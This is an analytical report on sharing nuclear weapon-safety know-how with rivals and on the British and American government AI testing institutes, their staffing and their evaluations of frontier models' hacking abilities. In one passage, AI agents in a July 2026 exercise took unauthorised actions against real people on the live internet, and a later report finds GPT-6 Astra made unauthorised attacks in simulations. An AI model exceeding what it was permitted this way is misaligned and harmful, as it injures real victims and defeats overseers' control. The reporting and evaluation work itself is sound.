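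China went on improving its weapons without American help. Hecker reports that China claimed to have demonstrated the safer kind of explosive in a nuclear test in July 1996. A 1994 Los Alamos paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with coded locks. If so, China got the technology despite the American refusal, which only meant that the Americans learned less about how China used it.

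Knowledge did pass from America to China on less secret subjects. From 1984 the Department of Energy trained Chinese specialists in nuclear safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether any nuclear material is missing. By July 1994 five of them had completed long visits to American laboratories. Their leader, Sun Zuxun, had also spent a year at a Los Alamos accelerator and later ran the China Institute of Atomic Energy. Hecker credits this group with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system. In 1981 the physicist Louis Rosen had advised a Chinese vice premier to send young scientists abroad for at least a year.

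### Pakistan, Russia and the need for trust

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States soon had reason to worry that extremists might get hold of one. It gave Pakistan about $100 million worth of basic protection but did not transfer its more advanced devices. Ding found that people on the Pakistani side were mistrustful too, and feared that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that the United States could use to disable the weapon.

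The fear was reasonable because, unlike a fence, a sealed electronic device can do things its supplier hasn't disclosed and only an expert could detect. The selection problem was especially severe for Pakistan, since the supplier was a foreign government with an obvious interest in being able to switch off Pakistani weapons. The Americans could have removed the doubt by explaining exactly how the device worked, but that would have revealed the secrets they were trying to keep.

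The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange between the United States and Russia, which began in 1994, covered sensitive subjects that the Chinese programme never reached. It built on work to keep nuclear materials secure, which American weapons laboratories and their Russian counterparts had begun after the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Hecker mentions that Los Alamos was also doing fusion research with the Russians. Many of the scientists already knew one another by the time they had to discuss warheads.

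The two sides also partly resolved the conflict between teaching and secrecy by agreeing in advance what was off limits and discussing procedures and general techniques rather than particular designs. This suited the Russians, who had designed advanced warheads for decades and could work out how to apply the techniques themselves. A less experienced recipient would have needed more explanation, which is where secrets are most likely to be revealed.

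### How much of weapons work is tacit

Ding's argument depends on the claim that complex weapons technology involves a good deal of tacit knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi. They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent and could not simply copy it. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the study, describes interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

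These designers had computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but said they relied on judgement, meaning a feel for what would work and for when to believe the program. They considered a prediction of a bomb's yield "pretty good" if the measured figure came within 25% of it. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up. A newcomer with a background in the right physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working alongside senior designers. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

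Manufacturing also depended on designers' judgement. Components picked up small nicks and scratches, and the manufacturers could not afford to discard or fully test every damaged part. They sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which damage mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, dealt with 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Anyone adding a safety device to a warhead would presumably also have to judge whether a small change affected the rest of the weapon, and a manual could not answer every such question.

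In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and its design differed significantly.

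A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the Soviet delay. The country had just been through a ruinous war, and producing plutonium was a huge industrial task that a description of the bomb did little to shorten. The British case fits a simple version of the thesis poorly, since Britain had people with experience and still struggled. This may be because each of them had seen only part of a very large project. If so, a government that hires one or two people from a large laboratory should not expect to gain the whole laboratory's abilities.

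The designers also had a motive for stressing judgement. As MacKenzie acknowledges, some of their testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, and it may have helped justify an elite whose jobs were at risk. They also worked on highly refined weapons, and simpler ones leave more room for error. This fits Ding's argument well, because it suggests that the need for tacit knowledge grows with complexity. But the interviews were about designing bombs, so they support Ding most strongly for safety features built into the warhead, and much less for a lock that an engineer can attach to the outside.

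### Other explanations for the pattern

Ding also considers whether political cost, law or the recipient's nuclear posture could explain the four results.

Complex devices require more trust and also carry more political risk, so four cases cannot separate the two effects on American willingness to help. Politicians who help an enemy with its nuclear weapons are easy for opponents to attack. If that risk had decided the matter, the United States should have been least willing to help in 1961 to 1963, when it came closest to war with the Soviet Union, but it shared the idea of the lock in those years. However, a speech gives opponents little to attack, while years of visits to a rival's weapons laboratories give them a great deal.

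Hecker's account of China makes this problem worse. Chinese and American weapons scientists had been visiting each other since the 1980s, and by 1994 they got on well. Contact then weakened, largely because Washington restricted it. Ding is right that the two sides lacked the relationship they needed for sensitive work, but this was partly the result of a political decision, so distrust after ten years of blocked contact can't be treated as an independent obstacle.

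The legal explanation is weaker for China than the Department of Energy's refusal suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that exploded one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China had done so in October 1964, so the treaty put it in the same category as Russia, with which the United States later signed an agreement to discuss warhead safety. Pakistan, however, did not test until 1998, so it is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. American lawyers therefore had a much better reason to object to giving it coded locks than to giving it fences. For Pakistan, the legal explanation and Ding's theory predict the same result.

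A country's nuclear posture, meaning how it deploys and controls its weapons, might affect whether it wants help. A state that keeps its warheads locked away and separate from its missiles has less use for a coded lock than one whose officers hold weapons ready to fire. Posture alone cannot explain China's case, since its scientists asked for the locks in the early 1980s and were still asking about weapon safety in 1994.

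Ding's explanation also rests on only four cases, so an irrelevant feature could fit them by chance. Suppose a researcher assigned each of the four recipients a "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, one would match the results exactly, with "yes" wherever the United States shared the device, and one would be the exact opposite, which would fit just as well. An irrelevant feature would therefore have a 1 in 8 chance of appearing to explain every case. A researcher who tried ten such features would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one that fit. Ding's explanation combines two features, which makes a good fit even easier to find.

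Ding did not pick features at random, and the interviews and archives give some evidence of what the people involved were thinking. The Pakistani fear of a kill switch is direct evidence that mistrust was an obstacle. But Russia is the only case in which the United States shared a complex device, and it differed from China and Pakistan in more than its scientific contacts. The Americans were alarmed about the security of Russia's arsenal after the Soviet collapse. Russia also already had advanced warheads, so its scientists had less to learn and the Americans risked giving away less. Russia had the greatest absorptive capacity of the three, to use a term Cohen and Levinthal applied to firms. That could account for much of the difference even if the American and Russian scientists had not known each other.

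The cases best support the view that earlier contact makes a complex device much easier to share and that a lack of contact is a serious obstacle. They do not show that contact is enough when a government is determined to refuse.

### Which AI safety methods are like a coded lock

Ding extends the argument to AI, where competing countries and companies may also want their rivals to be safe. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, draws the same comparison for China. It suggests that the United States may again have an interest in making a competitor safer, but warns that help with safety could also advance China's AI capabilities. It therefore presents cooperation on subjects such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting as safer than cooperation on technical matters.

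Those subjects and some technical measures resemble the early lock, because a competent recipient can act on the idea alone. One sentence is enough to explain a rule that no single employee may copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Roughly the same is true of a separate filter that screens a model's answers before the user sees them. Building a good filter takes work, but a company that can train a frontier model can do that work itself, and a rival that describes the general approach reveals little about its own model.

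Safety methods that are part of training more closely resemble the internal design of a warhead. To teach another developer how to make a model reliably follow its developers' intentions, researchers may have to explain what data they used, how they rewarded the model and what went wrong. Much of that would also help the other developer build a more capable model. Evaluation for dangerous abilities has a milder form of the same problem. A list of test questions is easy to share, but an evaluator who teaches a rival how to get the best performance out of a model on a hacking test also teaches the rival something about hacking with models.

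RAND's advice is sensible for the near term, but it mostly limits sharing to methods a competent rival could work out anyway. It often excludes the methods a rival most needs help with, because sharing them would reveal sensitive information. Under a policy of sharing only protocols, the Soviet Union would still have received its lock, but the warheads that worried Hecker in China would have been no safer.

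Software safety tools differ from weapon-safety devices because a developer can publish the tools' complete code. This partly answers the Pakistani objection, since a suspicious recipient can search the code for a kill switch. But the recipient needs staff who would recognise one, and a new regulator may not have them. A safety tool that is itself a trained model is harder to check, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights and be sure that it contains no hidden behaviour.

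Secrecy also hinders the sharing of safety methods within a single country. A developer that explains its methods to a regulator may fear that the details will reach a competitor, much as the weapons laboratories feared that theirs would reach a foreign government. The developer can describe its methods in general terms, as the Americans and Russians did, but a regulator with little experience of its own will learn less from such a description than the Russians did.

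If Ding is right about trust, governments must start building contacts before they need a complex method. RAND also concludes from the coded locks that dealings between technical experts now may make cooperation possible later. Such contacts can outlast a political setback, though often in a reduced form. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University worked with Chinese nuclear experts on reducing nuclear and radiological dangers. Brandt and Hecker (2023) note in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that this work built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down again, but in July 2026 American and Chinese experts met unofficially at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier, according to NTI (2026), the American non-profit that helped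 host the meeting.

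## Britain's AI Security Institute: recruiting specialists into government

In 2023 the British government decided to test frontier models itself, although few of its officials knew how. The idea came from a meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological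 weapons.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models, study safeguards and advise ministers and security agencies, but they cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million, or about $480 million, without saying how many years the money covers. It compared this with about $10 million for the institute's American counterpart for 2026 alone. Even spread over ten years, the British money would come to $48 million a year, nearly five times the American budget.

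The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that it hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May 2024 its technical team had passed 30. It now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and others from the intelligence agencies. The New York Times put the whole staff at about 100, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth "from dozens to hundreds" in two years. The newspaper may have counted only the technical staff.

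Specialists and career officials ran the research together. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist and Jade Leung chief technology officer. Nate Burnikell, deputy director of the research unit, set the research strategy and led the technical teams. He had previously worked on the government's Covid-19 response and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*. The mix was useful because Burnikell presumably knew how to get a ministry to make a decision, which a researcher from DeepMind would not know.

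### Hiring without open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to whoever wins a fair and open competition, a rule the Civil Service Commission enforces. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute got permission to depart from that rule.

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment initiative. The institute's department relied on the first ground, telling the Commission that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the department could not find the necessary AI skills elsewhere in government.

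Open competition exists partly to stop managers from giving public jobs to their friends, so the institute had to offer another safeguard. It introduced a demanding assessment with several interviews, some technical and some about how the candidate behaves at work. The Commission then worked with the institute to pilot "class approvals". Each one let the institute recruit a small number of people without open competition, provided that the type of role and the recruitment method stayed within agreed limits. The institute apparently did not have to justify each candidate separately.

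The institute reported regularly on its use of the approvals, and the Commission checked that it was meeting the conditions. As the Commission gained confidence, it expanded the pilot and raised the department's allowance of exceptions. It has since extended the approach to other organisations. The Commission also publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level in the senior civil service) and above, so the published list probably leaves out most of the institute's researchers.

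Hiring speed was a large part of the case for this approach. The Commission writes that such specialists normally expect to start work within a week of applying. It cites no evidence for that figure and does not say how close the institute came to it. Posts that require security clearance almost certainly take longer.

Technical interviews help select specialists only if the interviewers can judge the answers. By February 2024 the institute had senior researchers who could, but officials with much less expertise had to choose those first researchers. They had some help from Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it. Hogarth's early investment in Anthropic is some evidence that he can spot AI talent, though it is only one investment. The first recruits also came from laboratories whose published research other experts had already examined.

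Class approvals cannot explain much of this early growth, because the Commission dates the institute's request to 2024 and the 23 researchers had started by 5 February that year. The approvals probably mattered more for the growth from about 30 technical staff to over 100. The Commission is one of the two parties to the arrangement, and its account does not cover how many people the institute hired this way or how well they did.

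### Pay, nationality and length of stay

The AI Security Institute's job advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, with a closing date in July 2026, lists the pay scale. Each salary consists of base pay and a technical allowance.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
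| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up 39% to 50% of the total. It lets the institute pay much more for technical skill without raising base salary, which is the same at levels 6 and 7. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 a year at the top two levels.

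The institute's salaries are still far below what AI companies pay. The New York Times reported that many of the staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and $2 million is about ten times the institute's maximum salary of £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders. Unlike Meiji Japan, which paid its foreign engineers the going international rate, the institute pays its specialists a small fraction of theirs. Lack of money is probably not the main reason for the low pay. A hundred people on the maximum would cost £14.5 million a year in salaries, so an institute with £360 million could presumably pay some of them more if the government were willing to let public servants earn that much.

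To make up for lower pay, the AI Security Institute's job advert offers access to several frontier models before their release, plenty of computing power, chances to publish, and freedom from the pressure to build products. This appeals most to people who already care about AI risk and can afford to earn less, which may be good for motivation but reduces the number of candidates. The New York Times described recruiting as a challenge, and the institute has looked beyond London for staff. When it announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, it gave hiring "more top talent" as one of the reasons.

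According to the advert, the institute may be able to offer jobs to people of any nationality. Security clearance is a bigger obstacle than nationality, because this post needs a level of clearance that normally requires five years' residence in Britain. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team, joined after Harvard and so had probably not lived in Britain for that long. The institute may be able to make exceptions, or his post may have needed a lower clearance.

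Many of these specialists may not stay long. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to bring in scarce skills "for a fixed period", and some staff told the New York Times they were doing a "tour of duty". The advert also mentions secondments, under which staff may get different benefits.

The institute's leaders have changed often. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within the department in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a government AI adviser who had helped set up the institute, became its third director in August 2026. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for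 personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A head of institutional strategy moved to RAND, and a strategy principal left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Some of this expertise stayed in government. Leung stayed on as the institute's vice-chair, and Ilott now leads the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Most of the people who moved were managers or strategists, so their departures are poor evidence of how long engineers and evaluators stay.

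### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Its staff could work this quickly partly because the institute had been building progressively harder hacking tests since 2023.

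The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

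Mythos Preview failed a third test, on a simulated network that included industrial equipment. The institute's staff noticed that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. An inexperienced evaluator might have missed this and concluded that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. The staff also warned that their simulated companies had no active defenders and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

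Models soon outgrew these tests. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and a newer version of Mythos completed both simulated networks.

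### The tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Like the nuclear regulator in the Emirates, the institute had enough in-house expertise to make good use of a contractor's help.

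The AI Security Institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation. On 1 December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, without human help. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported.

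Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of such a run. The conditions were favourable, though, because the institute tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off and no human or AI defenders responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, so the results do not show whether they could have broken in from outside. The National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant advance but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

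De Zoete admitted that the institute had expected the test to last much longer. By Goldman's track-record standard, the institute's staff have earned more trust for testing current models than for predicting future ones.

They have also made serious mistakes as testers. On 28 July 2026 the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs an AI agent acted without authorisation on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. In its own report, the institute argued that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. The exercise did uncover it, but failed as a controlled experiment because it reached real victims. The institute disclosed the incident,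 changed its security arrangements and ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. Its advert for an engineer to help secure its research platform had closed nine days before the exercise. Running dangerous tests safely evidently takes skilled engineers as well as researchers who understand models.

### No power to compel, and no guarantee of access

Critics most often complain that the institute has expertise but no authority. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether it would get statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A minister in the House of Lords gave much the same answer that October. This hardly answers the question, because a regulator that oversees how hospitals or banks use AI cannot make a developer submit a model for testing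 before release. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a member called for a stronger statutory remit and regretted the absence of an AI bill. When the government promised new protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

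One argument against legal powers is that voluntary testing already works. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and Davies said that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits voluntary work with the British and American bodies for real improvements in its products' security. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it does not need to be forced, but its account is consistent with Davies's. However, both accounts describe companies that wanted the help, and the case for legal powers rests on what happens when a company doesn't want it.

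Even a willing company may be unable to provide access. On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. In the same exchange, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another speaker said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not an American citizen. In October, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest American models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* described this as the reversal of a White House ban after British lobbying. The ban cannot have stopped all testing in between, since the institute was running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late July.

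British legal powers would not have solved this problem, because Parliament cannot overrule an American export order. The institute's expertise at least gives American companies and officials a reason to want its help. But its staff cannot evaluate a model without access to it, and even when they have access, the company does not tell them how it trained the model.

### Hiring from the companies it tests

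The institute also recruits from the companies whose models it tests. Staff who hope to work for one of those companies in the future have a reason not to embarrass it. Those who came from a developer may share its assumptions about which risks matter, and a declaration of interests would not reveal that.

After joining the institute, Hogarth sold a stake in Anthropic to address a financial conflict of interest. The decision was expensive, as Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion. The sale removed the most obvious reason for bias at the top, but the institute cannot ask its researchers to give up their future careers in the same way. It can hire people with different backgrounds, since those from universities and intelligence agencies are less likely to share one company's habits.

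The institute's published results are some evidence of its independence, though some are stronger evidence than others. A finding that a model can break into a protected network warns the public but also shows how capable the model is, so its developer may not mind it much. The institute's September 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models is better evidence, because it could only harm the company's reputation. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot check whether it publishes unwelcome findings as readily as welcome ones.

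Making staff wait longer before joining a developer would reduce their temptation to treat developers leniently, but it would also make the institute's jobs less attractive to people who already give up most of their potential pay to take them.

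## The US testing center: expertise gained and lost

The United States created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain's. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the institute could look for experts at home more easily than any foreign government could. Three years later, it has been renamed twice and has no permanent director.

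The Commerce Department first renamed the institute on 3 June 2025, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. By the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had directed the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

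The center was renamed, but its main work changed less. It still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, looking mainly for risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is awkward for the center to protect American companies from such regulation while also judging their models.

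### A small staff with good access to models

Congress allocates the center $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, which brings its total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. At $2 million a year each, which some AI companies would pay, the yearly appropriation would cover five specialists.

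Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center. If the British institute has about 100, the American center has about 30, or somewhat more if the British figure leaves out non-technical staff. Its staff work in six teams, covering subjects such as cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents. None of the teams was hiring when NIST last updated *Careers at CAISSI* on 30 September 2026.

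Every employee of the center must be an American citizen, whereas the British institute can sometimes hire people of any nationality. The center therefore can't hire foreigners who already work on frontier models in San Francisco, where it has an office. Outsiders can also contribute as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

The center has nevertheless gained expertise. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical staff as widely considered among the strongest in Washington. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the center reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported. In May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

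Developers often give the center versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST (2026). This lets its staff measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Sharon Goldman's Fortune article *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026).

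### The dismissals of early 2025

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. The administration then planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare. Probationary employees are mostly recent recruits, whom an agency can dismiss more easily than established staff. President Biden's government had been recruiting AI specialists quickly. It had hired 250 by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 AI and technology experts in the year to September 2025. A cut aimed at recent recruits therefore threatened the specialists the government had just hired.

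Axios reported in February that the cuts would gut the institute (*Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*, 2025). But on 3 March NIST dismissed only 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number planned, according to Axios (2025). Forty-two of them worked in the offices that subsidise semiconductor manufacturing, and none of the 73 was technical staff.

The institute therefore kept its evaluators through that round. Some people may still have left because they expected to lose their jobs, since an expert with offers from several AI companies has little reason to wait to find out whether they will be dismissed. The Associated Press mentions departures from the center but does not say how many.

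### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). His removal came about two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, when the government particularly needed someone who understood such models.

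The department described the change more mildly. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. On this account, the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding.

The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic, and that some senior White House figures had not known of the appointment in advance. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, and that he had obviously lost it because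 of his Anthropic connection.

These accounts are compatible, since the White House's objection to Burns may be why the department moved in a different direction. The department gave no reason, so the anonymous explanation is the best available.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall knew how the government runs science, but had not come from a company that trains frontier models. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* reported that he resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary. In its April statement, which Mitchell quotes, the department called Fall the next director and did not mention a time limit.

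Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the department to justify both departures, citing reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns (Khanna, 2026). The evidence is much weaker for Fall, because the department confirmed Fall's resignation. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

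### The halt to published evaluations

In June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government implemented Trump's executive order of 2 June. It came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

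The order gave part of the testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities (Budd, 2026). Some officials believed this duplicated the center's work, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. A White House spokeswoman answered that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

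Some secrecy is justified, because a report that explained how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. But a public report can leave out those details. Britain's institute published how often Mythos Preview succeeded in its simulated attacks without publishing instructions for them.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that published results help companies and researchers build better tests, and that the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about insecure models.

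The halt was also less complete than most accounts suggest. On 17 July the center released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model (NIST, 2026). Six days later it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which it wrote with the British institute.

That assessment used the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network as the British tests of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The center released its report a week after the model came out, which shows that it could still produce useful public work at short notice.

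Both July reports were about Chinese models. Khanna complained that even these had shrunk, because the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI plan had asked for such work. Outside collaboration continued after the halt. In late October, Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

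A long halt in publishing would make expertise harder to keep. Researchers who want colleagues elsewhere to see their work would have less reason to take the job. The British institute offers chances to publish partly to make up for low pay. Members of Congress, who cannot check a hacking evaluation themselves, would also lose a public track record for judging the center.

### Closer to the White House

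In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, The Information reported, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions on AI. By 8 November officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

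The administration's argument has some support from June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the blocked model days beforehand and that Fall was briefed on its abilities, but that the evaluations had little influence. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more. In that case the center had expertise that decision-makers did not use, and moving its leaders closer to them might help.

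Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, though they had no example of an altered finding. The center's staff already had reason to be careful about unwelcome results, because they had seen one director lose the job within four days and the administration restrict their reports. Reporting directly to the White House would give them more reason to be careful.

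Transformer also points out that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This may mean that the American center is finding fewer weaknesses, but it can test in classified settings, and its findings there might never appear in a company's report.

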